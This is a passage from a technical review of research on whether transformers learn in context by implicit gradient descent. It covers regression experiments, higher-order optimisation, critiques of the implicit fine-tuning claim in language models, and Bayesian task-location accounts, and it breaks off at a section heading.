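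On 10,000 new problems, the two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. The researchers also compared the layers' sensitivities, meaning how much a prediction changes when the query changes slightly. For a linear model, the sensitivities are the implicit weights, and they were almost perfectly aligned between the two layers. When the inputs were larger than any in training, both layers got worse by the same amount.

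The researchers also compared the weights themselves. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights visibly matched the hand-set ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. This is much better evidence that the trained network carries out gradient descent than accuracy scores are.

Still, a single layer of linear attention can't do much besides one step of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that one such step is the best the layer can achieve on this kind of problem, so any successful training should produce it.

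The same sum can also be described as kernel smoothing, a long-established statistical method that predicts by adding up known outputs, each weighted by how similar its example is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step from zero is equivalent to this, but they consider the description too limited because it covers only a single layer, whereas each layer in a deeper network builds on the previous layer's updates.

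"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" also describes its trained networks as mesa-optimisers, citing Hubinger and colleagues. The term fits a single layer poorly, because one layer of linear attention evaluates a fixed formula once and doesn't search for anything. The case for calling these networks optimisers depends on how networks with more layers behave.

### More layers, and a modified rule

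With more layers, the match with plain gradient descent weakened. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applied the same attention layer twice, and its loss was lower than that of two gradient steps. To describe what it was doing they needed a modified rule, which they called GD++. Along with each gradient step, GD++ also transforms the inputs:

x ← x − γXXᵀx

Here X is the table of all the example inputs, Xᵀ is that table with rows and columns swapped, and γ is a number the researchers tuned to fit the network.

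The transformation helps gradient descent when the loss rises steeply in some directions and gently in others, as it usually does. A learning rate small enough for the steep directions is too slow for the gentle ones. GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the steep directions, which makes the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises, more even. If the curvature is 8 in one direction and 1 in another, then with γ = 0.1 these become 0.32 and 0.81, and the ratio of the larger to the smaller falls from 8 to about 2.5.

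GD++ matched the looped network very closely. It also matched a network with five separate layers, but only after the researchers tuned a learning rate and a γ for each layer. A simple rescaling no longer made the five-layer network's weights match the hand-set ones, so the evidence for this network comes mostly from its behaviour. The match was also worse on inputs far from the training inputs.

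A single softmax attention head, the kind used in standard transformers, could not match one gradient step because its output is always a weighted average of the values. In the worked example, the scores are 3 and 6, so softmax gives the two outputs weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The result is about 3.9, and no choice of query could raise it above 4 without extra scaling.

A second head greatly improved the fit because the network learned to subtract one head's output from the other's, which cancelled most of the distortion. The network still had trouble getting its loss as low as that of gradient descent. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, also reduced performance and similarity to gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process", and suggested that transformers might learn from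 prompts in several ways.

The researchers also extended the idea beyond straight lines. Transformers contain small neural networks, called multilayer perceptrons, that process each token separately. If one of these first converts x into a richer set of features, the attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. When the researchers trained such a transformer on sine waves, its predictions were much like those of a neural network whose last layer they had updated with one gradient step.

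### Ridge regression and least squares

A month earlier, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, had compared trained transformers with several algorithms at once. One of these was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It minimises the squared error plus λw², where λ sets the size of the penalty. For a single weight, the solution is

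w = (x₁y₁ + … + x_Ny_N) / (x₁² + … + x_N² + λ)

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the ridge regression weight is 10 / (5 + λ). With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares and the prediction at x = 3 is 6. With λ = 1, the prediction is 5. One gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives a prediction of 1.5. Because the algorithms give different predictions for the same prompt, a network's answers indicate which algorithm it most resembles.

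Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out either a gradient step or an exact ridge regression update that takes in one example at a time. They then trained networks of different depths on problems with eight numbers per input. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor in absolute terms. Those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fitted the data perfectly, and the deep networks agreed with the set that least squares conventionally picks, which has the smallest weights.

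When the researchers added random noise to the outputs, the best-fitting λ grew with the noise. At every noise level, it was the Bayes-optimal value for problems generated this way. This fits how the networks were trained, since any network that minimises its average error must answer much as the optimal predictor would, whatever its internal method. The result is therefore better evidence of what the network computes than of how it computes it.

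To study how the network reaches its answer, Akyürek and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to read quantities from its internal vectors. The sum of the products xy, which is 10 in the worked example, became readable at around layer 7, and the least-squares weight at around layer 12. This order is consistent with a network that first collects the data and then solves for w. However, gradient descent and ridge regression both use the sum of products, so finding it doesn't show which one the network uses, and the researchers called this evidence preliminary.

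### Faster than gradient descent

Fu and colleagues argued that deep transformers don't use gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer network the same way Garg and colleagues had, and for each layer they fitted a new output step that turned the layer's internal vectors into a prediction. The predictions improved from layer to layer, as they would in an algorithm that repeats a step, but they improved too fast for that algorithm to be gradient descent.

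The rate was much closer to that of iterative Newton's method, which is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the worked example, the exact weight is 10 divided by 5. Newton's method finds 1/5 without dividing, by improving a guess m:

m_new = 2m − 5m²

From a starting guess of 0.1, m becomes 0.15, then 0.1875, then 0.1992. Multiplying by 10 gives weights of 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Three steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 give 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156. Each Newton step squares the relative error, whereas each of these gradient steps removes only a quarter of it. (With one weight, a well-chosen learning rate would reach 2 at once. With 20 weights and uneven curvature, no single rate can do that.)

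Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of Fu and colleagues' network made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network's progress grew exponentially with the layer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. When the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer network still matched about 21 Newton iterations.

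The speed matters more than the overall similarity of the answers, which is high for both methods because they and the transformer eventually approach the same solution. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of error, the transformer scored 0.991 against Newton's method and 0.957 against gradient descent. BFGS, another second-order method, tracked the network's progress about as well as Newton's method did, so Fu and colleagues claimed only that the network approximates some second-order method.

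The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues was smaller than it looked. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024), which von Oswald co-wrote, proved that GD++ is itself a second-order method, with a speed of the same order as Newton's method. Both groups had found deep networks that correct for curvature. Plain gradient descent describes one layer of linear attention well but not deeper networks. The broader claim that the layers repeatedly improve a solution fits both sets of results.

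Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved that every layer of a linear transformer maintains an implicit weight vector for a regression problem. The theorem holds for any linear transformer, whatever its weights and data, so the vector's existence doesn't show that training has produced a learning algorithm. Training does affect how well the vector improves from layer to layer. In their experiments with prompts of varying noisiness, trained networks improved the vector with a method that was more elaborate than GD++ and adjusted to the amount of noise.

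So many of these studies found something like gradient descent because attention can readily perform the operations it needs on linear problems. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) points out that attention multiplies its inputs together, and gradient descent on a linear problem needs little more than multiplication and addition. The exact solution needs a division, which gradient descent approximates by repeating those two operations. Newton's method avoids the division in a similar way. These algorithms suit both the architecture and the problem, but we can infer little from this about problems without a known formula.

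### Softmax attention and kernels

Most of the exact results were for linear attention, which widely used language models have generally not relied on. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, October 2025) brought the results closer to those models. It also moved from predicting numbers to choosing between classes, which is more like choosing the next token.

One layer of softmax attention can carry out one step of kernel gradient descent, which replaces the plain product of x and x_query with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The softmax supplies the kernel by raising e to the power of each score. For inputs of equal length, this value falls smoothly as the distance between the example and the query grows, so nearby examples count for much more than distant ones.

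Softmax also divides by the sum of the similarities. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as a learning rate that adapts to the context and shrinks when many examples lie near the query. They trained single layers on problems with five classes and 100 examples, and the layers' predictions nearly matched those of a gradient descent step with this adaptive rate. Some layers instead learned to attend to the examples furthest from the query and rule out their classes.

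The adaptive learning rate departs from ordinary gradient descent because it makes the step size depend on the query. An ordinary learner finishes its update before it receives the query. The same formula is also a similarity-weighted average of the examples' labels, so kernel smoothing describes it at least as naturally. The result brings the account closer to real transformers, but it covers only one layer without a multilayer perceptron.

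*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) continues the theoretical work on softmax attention. It shows that transformers with suitable weights can also solve a standard classification problem by a form of gradient descent that fixes the length of each step.

### What the optimisation account requires

None of the networks in these experiments had read any text, and whether the account extends to GPT models is a separate question. Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless stated their hypothesis for transformers in general: when a transformer learns in context, its forward pass reduces a loss that it has constructed from the data in the prompt. For a prompt to fit that description, four things have to be present:

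- Input-output pairs. These were (1, 2) and (2, 4) in the worked example. With no pairs, the attention sum has no terms and the prediction stays where it started. The pairs need not be labelled examples, however. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that in language any two tokens could serve as an input and an output.
- A loss computed from those pairs. It was squared error in the regression experiments, and in the classification experiments it was a measure based on the probability of the correct class.
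- A learner whose parameters change. This is the w that went from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.875, not the transformer's own weights, and it may exist only implicitly.
- An update within one forward pass. The number of layers therefore limits the number of steps, which is why a 12-layer network has no room for 2,000 steps of plain gradient descent. Some later work relaxes this condition and spreads the steps over several generated tokens.

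## Does the gradient-descent account hold for trained language models? 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, the same month as von Oswald and colleagues' paper on small networks, Dai, Sun and colleagues made a similar claim about ordinary language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They described learning from a prompt as "implicit finetuning". Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it a little further on new examples. Dai and colleagues argued that solved examples in a prompt have much the same effect, but only while the model is processing that prompt.

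Dai and colleagues' claim is bolder than the one about regression because the learner in their account is the language model itself, with more than a billion weights, rather than a small implicit model, such as a single weight w, inside von Oswald and colleagues' networks. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) called this bolder claim the "strong" correspondence and warned that the two groups used "gradient descent" to mean different things. Evidence about one claim may therefore have little bearing on the other.

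### Splitting attention into two terms

Dai and colleagues began with the attention sum and dropped the softmax, as von Oswald and colleagues had. Without the softmax, attention is a plain sum over tokens, so it splits into one part for the new question and one for the demonstrations:

output = W_ZSL q + ΔW_ICL q = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q

Here q is the current token's query vector. W_ZSL, the zero-shot term, is the matrix formed by summing value times key over the tokens of the new question. ΔW_ICL is the same sum over the demonstration tokens.

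For example, suppose keys and values are single numbers. The new question has one token, with key 1 and value 3, and the demonstrations have two, with keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4. Then W_ZSL is 3 × 1 = 3, and ΔW_ICL is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. The demonstrations have the same effect as adding 10 to a weight of 3, so if q is 0.5, the output rises from 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to 13 × 0.5 = 6.5.

Gradient descent on a simple linear layer also adds a sum of products to the weights. Each product is an example's input times an error signal, which gives the direction and distance that the output should move. In ΔW_ICL, the keys replace the inputs and the values replace the error signals. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients".

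In the regression derivation, the values really were errors, because a learner that starts at w = 0 misses each y by exactly y. Dai and colleagues did not derive the values in a GPT model from any loss. Blaine, in the LessWrong post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, objected that the same rearrangement works for any attention layer, so by this standard every transformer would be doing gradient descent. That would include a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. (Later work, including *Learning without training* (2025), describes the effect of any context as an implicit change of weights.)

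An instruction written next to the question, such as "Let's think step by step", belongs to the first term, W_ZSL. Dai and colleagues treat W_ZSL as the initial parameters, which the demonstrations then update by ΔW_ICL. Without demonstrations, ΔW_ICL is zero. Changing the instruction changes W_ZSL, but the theory doesn't explain why one wording should give a better starting point than another. In Dai and colleagues' own experiments, the template for news articles opened with an instruction to classify them as World, Sports, Business or Technology. In the runs without demonstrations, that instruction was entirely part of W_ZSL, which the theory takes as given.

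### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

The algebra would hold for any weights, so the case for implicit fine-tuning depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-type models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets, most of which involved judging the sentiment of a sentence or review. They either put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and tested it without any in the prompt.

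Dai and colleagues designed the fine-tuning to resemble prompting. It changed only the weights that produce keys and values, and it used each example once, in the same order as in the prompt. They then listed the examples, their order and the focus on attention as properties that the two methods share, but as Blaine pointed out, the researchers had imposed these similarities themselves.

Demonstrations in the prompt improved the smaller model's accuracy more than twice as much as fine-tuning did, even though fine-tuning used the learning rate that worked best on the validation data. Averaged across the six datasets, the model scored 55% with neither, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with demonstrations.

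Dai and colleagues reported four measures of similarity. Two use the cosine between vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| What they measured | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
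| Cosine between attention weights on the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Agreement in how they rank the demonstration tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random rankings |

The first measure is the percentage of questions the model got right with demonstrations, among those it got wrong without help and right after fine-tuning. It provides little evidence about the mechanism, because a method that answered every question correctly would score 100% however it worked.

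For the second measure, the researchers recorded how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved the output of each attention layer, then did the same for demonstrations. The two changes were more alike than random ones. However, a random change usually makes a model worse, while fine-tuning and demonstrations both make it better. Blaine suggested that any two changes that improve performance might resemble each other more than they resemble noise, whatever the mechanism.

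Deutch and colleagues also found a problem in the arithmetic. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting the original output from the new one. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and two unrelated random changes each have length √3 and are at right angles to z. Adding either change to z gives a vector of length 2. Rescaling halves this vector, so it contains only half of z, and subtracting z leaves −z/2 in both results. This gives the two unrelated changes a similarity of 0.25, which is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.187 with the rescaling and 0.102 without it.

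The third measure compares attention weights directly. Blaine noted that its highest value on any dataset was 0.687, whereas two identical linear models should score 1. That value came from the larger model on the sentiment dataset SST2, where the score was also 0.687 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not brought the model any closer to the prompted one. Deutch and colleagues objected that the measure mostly reflects the attention weights from before either method changed them. When they compared only the changes, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

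Dai and colleagues also built a form of attention modelled on gradient descent with momentum, a standard addition that carries part of earlier updates into later ones. A small model trained with it averaged 54.7% on six tasks, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary one, and they saw this as support for their theory. But they also observed that the change makes attention favour recent tokens. Earlier work had found that favouring recent tokens helps language models, so the improvement has a simpler explanation.

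### The same test on untrained models

Blaine's objection to the algebra suggests that a model with random weights is a better baseline than random changes. Such a model can't learn from demonstrations, because that ability comes from pretraining. If it scores as well as a trained model, the scores can't be evidence that the trained model has acquired a learning algorithm.

Deutch and colleagues ran this comparison with their corrected measures. They tested the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model, a completely untrained version, and a version that kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and layer normalisation. These are the averages across five of the six datasets:

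| Model | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and layer normalisation only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference to the scores for attention outputs, so this measure gives the theory little support. For attention weights, the trained model scored higher on average, but much of its lead came from one dataset, where it scored 0.31 and the untrained model scored 0.05. On two of the other four datasets, the untrained model scored slightly higher. Deutch and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence for the strong correspondence in its current form. They added that their measures assume a match in every layer and could miss a learning process confined to a few layers.

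### Layer causality

The structure of a transformer also gives reason to doubt that a forward pass could imitate fine-tuning. In a 24-layer model, the effect of the demonstrations on layer 5 can depend only on what layers 1 to 4 have computed, because later layers have not run yet. In fine-tuning, the backward pass starts from the error at the end of the model, so the update to layer 5 also depends on layers 6 to 24. Deutch and colleagues called the restriction on the forward pass "layer causality".

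They then designed a version of gradient descent that respects it:

- Take the output of one attention layer and pass it directly to the model's final prediction step, as though the later layers did not exist. Earlier research had found that intermediate layers often predict the next token fairly well.
- Measure the loss of that early prediction against the token that actually came next.
- Use this loss to update that layer's weights and no others.
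- Do this for every layer, then move on to the next token in the demonstrations.

This layer-causal procedure resembled prompting more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did. Across the six datasets, the average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights, although both scores fell on the news dataset. The procedure also scored clearly higher than the untrained models on changes in attention weights.

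The scores were still low, and the improvement may not come from layer causality. The new procedure made much larger updates, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out the size of the updates as the cause. A forward pass also could not easily carry out the procedure, because it requires the derivative of the softmax, which they thought a single attention layer could not plausibly compute.

*In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm* reaches a related conclusion from theory. It equates one linearised attention layer with one gradient step on a specially chosen dataset, and compares a stack of layers to training one layer at a time. The single-layer result needs no assumptions about the model's weights, which the paper presents as an advantage. But because the result holds for all weights, it is also open to Blaine's objection.

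### Gradient descent and prompting in LLaMa-7B

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024; first version 2023) questioned whether the regression experiments were relevant to language models at all. The networks in those experiments were trained only to learn from examples, so their weights need not resemble those produced by pretraining on ordinary text.

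Shen and colleagues compared the weights of LLaMa-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters, with those von Oswald and colleagues had constructed by hand. At LLaMa's size, the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices had far fewer values near zero. This is weak evidence against the gradient-descent account, because a matrix of mostly zeros can become dense when expressed in different coordinates, and there is no reason to expect a trained model to use the coordinates a researcher would find convenient.

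Their next argument was that reordering the demonstrations can change a language model's answers considerably, but makes no difference to standard gradient descent, which averages the error over all the examples before it changes any weights. Deutch and colleagues replied that order does matter when gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. But Shen and colleagues had also tested two common variants of gradient descent. Across ten orderings of eight news examples, LLaMa's predictions varied much more with prompting than with either variant. The reply therefore refutes the simplest form of the argument, but doesn't explain the size of the difference.

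Their main experiment compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification datasets, using one, two, four or eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value weights in a single layer, since the regression work suggested that an implicit learner might be found there. They used three measures:

- Accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, not just the most probable of the permitted labels.
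- Token overlap, the share of the ten most probable next tokens that two versions of the model have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity, which also compares the probabilities of the shared tokens and lowers the score when fewer tokens are shared.

The last two measures can detect when two methods give the same answer but differ on every other token. As a baseline, Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with itself, using the same demonstrations in a different order. Prompting resembled its reordered version much more than it resembled any form of fine-tuning, with a clear gap on all three measures.

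Part of this gap probably comes from how they fine-tuned. They trained for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which invites overfitting, while Dai and colleagues made a single pass. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model scored 42% on news topics and 49% on SST2. With 512 examples, it scored 69% and 75%. Fine-tuned models also had little overlap with one another when the learning rate or the length of training differed. Low overlap between prompting and one fine-tuned model is weaker evidence against the theory if two fine-tuned models can differ just as much. The experiment shows that prompting is not equivalent to fine-tuning as people normally practise it. It is weaker evidence on whether prompting is equivalent to one or two well-chosen gradient steps, which might be all that a forward pass can perform.

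### Later tests on pretrained models

Two 2025 papers confirmed the difference on newer models. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared the internal activity of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same examples. The activity was somewhat similar in the first and last layers but did not match in the middle ones, where they expected the model to process the demonstrations as a whole. They then trained models to reproduce the activity that demonstrations cause before fine-tuning them. With four training examples, this raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on SST2 from 65% to 90%. Some weight changes can therefore capture much of what demonstrations do, but ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't find them.

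In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) gave a small Llama model a passage of text, either in the prompt or through a single gradient update to its weights, and asked questions about it. The model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt and 47.3% after the update. When the researchers first trained the model to benefit from such updates, accuracy after the update rose to 58.6%, and to 72.0% when they also restricted the update to a simpler form. In this experiment, a gradient step approached the effect of a prompt only when the model had first been trained for it.

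The best evidence for the account comes from *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024), which uses a test from psychology instead of comparing prompting with fine-tuning. English speakers can say "Alice gave Bob a book" or "Alice gave a book to Bob", and people who have just heard one form are more likely to use it themselves. The effect is stronger when that form is unusual for the verb. A learner that corrects its errors would behave this way, because a surprising sentence produces a larger error and so a larger update.

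GPT-2 models did not show the stronger effect after surprising sentences. In Llama 2 models, the effect was in the expected direction, but the results were mostly too noisy to be certain. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model showed it clearly in sentences with pronouns, such as "gave him a book", but less clearly in others. The sentences contained no questions or answers, so any error signal had to come from predicting ordinary text. However, the test can't distinguish gradient descent from other kinds of error-driven learning.

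In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error signal inside Llama models. They recorded the models' internal activity after a sentence and added it to new runs without that sentence. This moved the models towards the sentence's form, but did not reproduce the stronger effect of surprising sentences. The recordings did contain information about the error, and editing it changed the models' preferences as an error-driven account predicts.

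*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the theory to prompts in which every example comes with a score. It proves that attention with particular weights can imitate a reinforcement learning method that favours high-scoring examples, and it finds that real models do move towards such examples. Many other mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, so this finding does not show that pretrained models use that method.

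### What survives for few-shot prompts

Little evidence still supports the claim that demonstrations amount to fine-tuning the language model itself. None of these experiments rules out a narrower claim, that a few layers update some small implicit learner, but none of them found such a learner in a pretrained model. Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about where it might be, because there are too many possible subsets of weights to search.

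The narrower claim is more plausible for some prompts than for others. Blaine's example is a list of countries and their capitals that ends with a question about Germany. The model already has the answer, Berlin, stored, and the list only shows that it should answer the question rather than, say, write more questions. Reynolds and McDonell's task-location account explains this without any optimisation. Blaine thought that large models might still fit something to the examples when a prompt pairs numbers by an unfamiliar rule, because they then have no stored answer to retrieve.

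## The argument from a prompt that contains no examples: 2023 to 2024

The optimisation account relies on example pairs in the prompt, such as countries and their capitals, but a question followed by "Let's think step by step" contains none. At the end of their paper comparing prompting with fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues noted that phrases such as "Think step by step" improve answers to prompts without examples. They wrote that such evidence "may suggest" that an algorithm like gradient descent cannot fully describe in-context learning. The passage was already in the paper's first version, *Revisiting In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Analogy* (2023).

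This appears to be the most explicit statement of the argument in print, and it is only a few sentences long. Shen and colleagues did not state its premises or explain why a prompt without examples would be a problem for the theory.

### Two versions of the argument

Written out in full, the argument has two versions. The no-data version is about what the prompt lacks:

1. On the optimisation account, a prompt improves a model's answers because the forward pass reduces a loss that it computes from input-output pairs in the prompt.
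2. A question followed by the step-by-step phrase contains no input-output pairs. The phrase is also the same for every task, so it provides no error signal for the task at hand.
3. The forward pass therefore has nothing to optimise on.
4. The phrase still makes the model's answers much more accurate.
5. This improvement is a case of in-context learning.
6. Optimisation alone therefore cannot explain in-context learning.

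The one-pass version is about when the improvement happens:

1. The optimisation account describes what happens within one forward pass.
2. The improvement arises over many forward passes, as the model writes out its reasoning and then takes that reasoning as input.
3. An account of one pass does not explain what a series of passes achieves when each adds to the input of the next.
4. The improvement is a case of in-context learning.
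5. Optimisation alone therefore cannot explain in-context learning.

The two versions of the argument are independent. The one-pass version also applies to few-shot chain-of-thought prompts, which do contain data. The no-data version applies to any instruction that helps, such as "Translate English to French", whether or not the model writes out steps. "Think step by step" is an especially clear case of the no-data version because, unlike an ordinary instruction, it doesn't name the task.

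Both versions assume the wide sense of in-context learning. Shen and colleagues' paper is inconsistent on this point. Their formal definition involves a handful of examples, which excludes the phrase "think step by step", but in their closing remark they treat the phrase as evidence about in-context learning.

The third premise of the one-pass version can also be challenged, because the theory might apply to each pass in turn. Once the model has written "8 golf balls", the next pass has more text to process. The one-pass version therefore shows that the theory is incomplete, but not that it is wrong about any single pass. Researchers have since tried to fill the gap by treating written steps as steps of gradient descent, as in the training method that *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes to Huang and colleagues.

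### The phrase as a regression token

The earlier regression example makes the no-data version concrete. The prompt contained the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a layer of linear attention predicted the output at x = 3 by computing

0.05 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 1.5

To add an instruction to this prompt, a researcher would have to encode it as another token with an x and a y, because the layer accepts nothing else. With x = 0 and y = 0, the token adds 0 × 0 × 3 = 0 to the sum, and the prediction stays at 1.5. If the researcher removes both examples and leaves only this token, the prediction is 0, the same as for an empty prompt.

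Other encodings risk giving the layer false data. If the phrase is encoded as (1, 1), it contradicts the first example, in which an input of 1 gives an output of 2. The prediction rises to 1.65, which is closer to the correct answer of 6 only because one small step falls so far short of it. Least squares, which predicted exactly 6 from the two examples, would now choose a weight of 11/6 and predict 5.5.

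The phrase has to be the same for every task, and (0, 0) is the only pair that fits every function of the form y = wx. The pair (3, 6), for example, fits y = 2x but would be false in a prompt based on y = 5x. The pair (0, 0) fits whatever the value of w, so it carries no information about w.

Shen and colleagues found a related problem in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which multiplies the attention sum by η/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. With no demonstrations, this factor becomes infinite. The problem is partly one of notation, since a trained layer contains a fixed number such as 0.05, and multiplying an empty sum by that number gives zero. But a fixed number gives the right step size for only one value of N. As Shen and colleagues pointed out, the construction doesn't explain how a model would find the right factor for prompts of different lengths.

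The example shows that the regression set-up has no place for instructions, but it doesn't show that a transformer can't use them. The hand-set weights treat every token as data, whereas a language model can learn from ordinary text that some sentences state facts and others introduce what comes next.

### Objections about coverage

Other researchers made parts of the argument, usually while arguing against something else. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, come closest to the one-pass version. They objected that small-scale studies ignored how language builds complex text from reusable parts. These studies trained models either on prompts in the same format as the test prompts, as in the regression experiments, or on text generated by a fixed set of simple random processes. Hahn and Goyal wrote that such set-ups make it hard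 to explain the flexibility of real models, including their ability to give intermediate steps when prompted.

They object to the training data, and this objection also counts against some versions of the task-location account. They don't argue from prompts without examples. The work they cite on intermediate steps includes studies by Wei and colleagues and by Nye and colleagues, who put worked examples in their prompts. They also note that proofs about optimisation inside transformers don't explain how ordinary text would produce such an ability.

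Their experiments support the point about training data. They trained GPT-2-style models of 14 to 85 million parameters on artificial documents about 30 objects and 10 functions that turn one object into another. Even the largest model learned only to apply a single function when each document listed inputs and outputs for one function, much like the regression prompts. Models trained on documents generated by short random programs, which combined and repeated operations, could also do other tasks, such as finding the missing link between two objects.

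One test required models to apply two functions in succession that had never appeared in the same program. The largest model failed when it had to answer directly. Even the smallest model, with two layers, succeeded when the examples in the prompt showed the intermediate result before the answer. Showing the intermediate result after the answer helped only the larger models, and helped them less.

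Hahn and Goyal also proved a result that may explain this. The number of errors an ideal predictor makes while working out a function from examples has an upper limit, which rises with the length of the function's description. To answer directly, the predictor must work out both functions together. With a chain of thought, the limit for each step depends, on average, on the length of only one function's description. This accounts for a benefit from written steps without invoking gradient descent, but only when the prompt contains examples of those steps.

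Anwar and colleagues divided theories of in-context learning into two groups, pattern-matching learned in pretraining and mesa-optimisation. They raised the question of coverage more directly, but against the pattern-matching theories, which include task location. They objected that these theories explain only learning from demonstrations, although models can also learn from other sources, such as feedback during an interaction. The theories also failed to explain how a model learns several tasks in one prompt or learns a new kind of task.

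Their complaint about mesa-optimisation was instead that they had found very little research on more complex problems. They considered the evidence overwhelming for simple supervised problems, in which the prompt gives the correct outputs. They also described a mesa-optimiser as generating its own learning signal from data in the context. If a model could do that without correct outputs, the second premise of the no-data version would fail, but results on supervised problems don't show that it can.

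Lampinen and colleagues provide the best support for the premise that the effect of "think step by step" counts as in-context learning. They pointed out that models adapt to instructions even without instruction tuning, and that a description of the task sometimes works nearly as well as examples. They proposed that learning from instructions and learning from examples both come from training on sequences in which earlier context helps predict what follows. However, they suggested that different kinds of in-context learning may have different mechanisms, which might interact or interfere with each other. If so, one of those mechanisms could be gradient descent even if the others are not.

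### The task-location account as Bayesian inference

Reynolds and McDonell had described task location informally. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave it a mathematical form. They assumed that each pretraining document follows a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, in which a name comes first, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the rest of a document, a model has to infer its concept from the beginning. A prompt that gives Albert Einstein's and Mahatma Gandhi's nationalities and ends with "Marie Curie was" leads the model to the same concept, and so to "Polish". In general,

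P(output | prompt) = the sum over all concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

On this account, a prompt helps by making the right concept more probable. The equation doesn't require examples, because any text can be evidence about the kind of document it belongs to.

Some invented numbers show how this could apply to the phrase. Suppose that, after an arithmetic question, 20% of pretraining documents continue with a worked solution and 80% with a bare answer. Suppose also that "Let's think step by step" is 100 times as common before a worked solution as before a bare answer. Adding the phrase then raises the probability of a worked solution from 20% to about 96% (odds of 1:4 become 25:1). If the model answers correctly 80% of the time when it writes a solution and 15% of the time when it doesn't, its accuracy rises from 28% to 77.5%.

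The calculation explains why the phrase makes the model write out steps, but not why the steps help, since it assumes accuracies of 80% and 15%. It also goes beyond what Xie, Liang and colleagues proved, because their theorems cover only prompts made of examples. They showed that, as examples accumulate, an ideal predictor approaches the best possible accuracy if the right concept is distinct enough from the others. So the objection that a theory covers only demonstrations applies to the proofs on both sides. However, the Bayesian equation extends to the phrase without any changes, whereas the attention sum has no term for it.

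Xie, Liang and colleagues also trained models on artificial text with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned to use examples in a prompt. Standard LSTMs have no attention layers, so they can't be using the attention-based construction for gradient descent. In some settings, the models did better with no examples than with a few, as GPT-3 sometimes did. A string of examples doesn't look much like an ordinary document, so it can obscure a concept as well as indicate it.

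### Evidence from wrong answers

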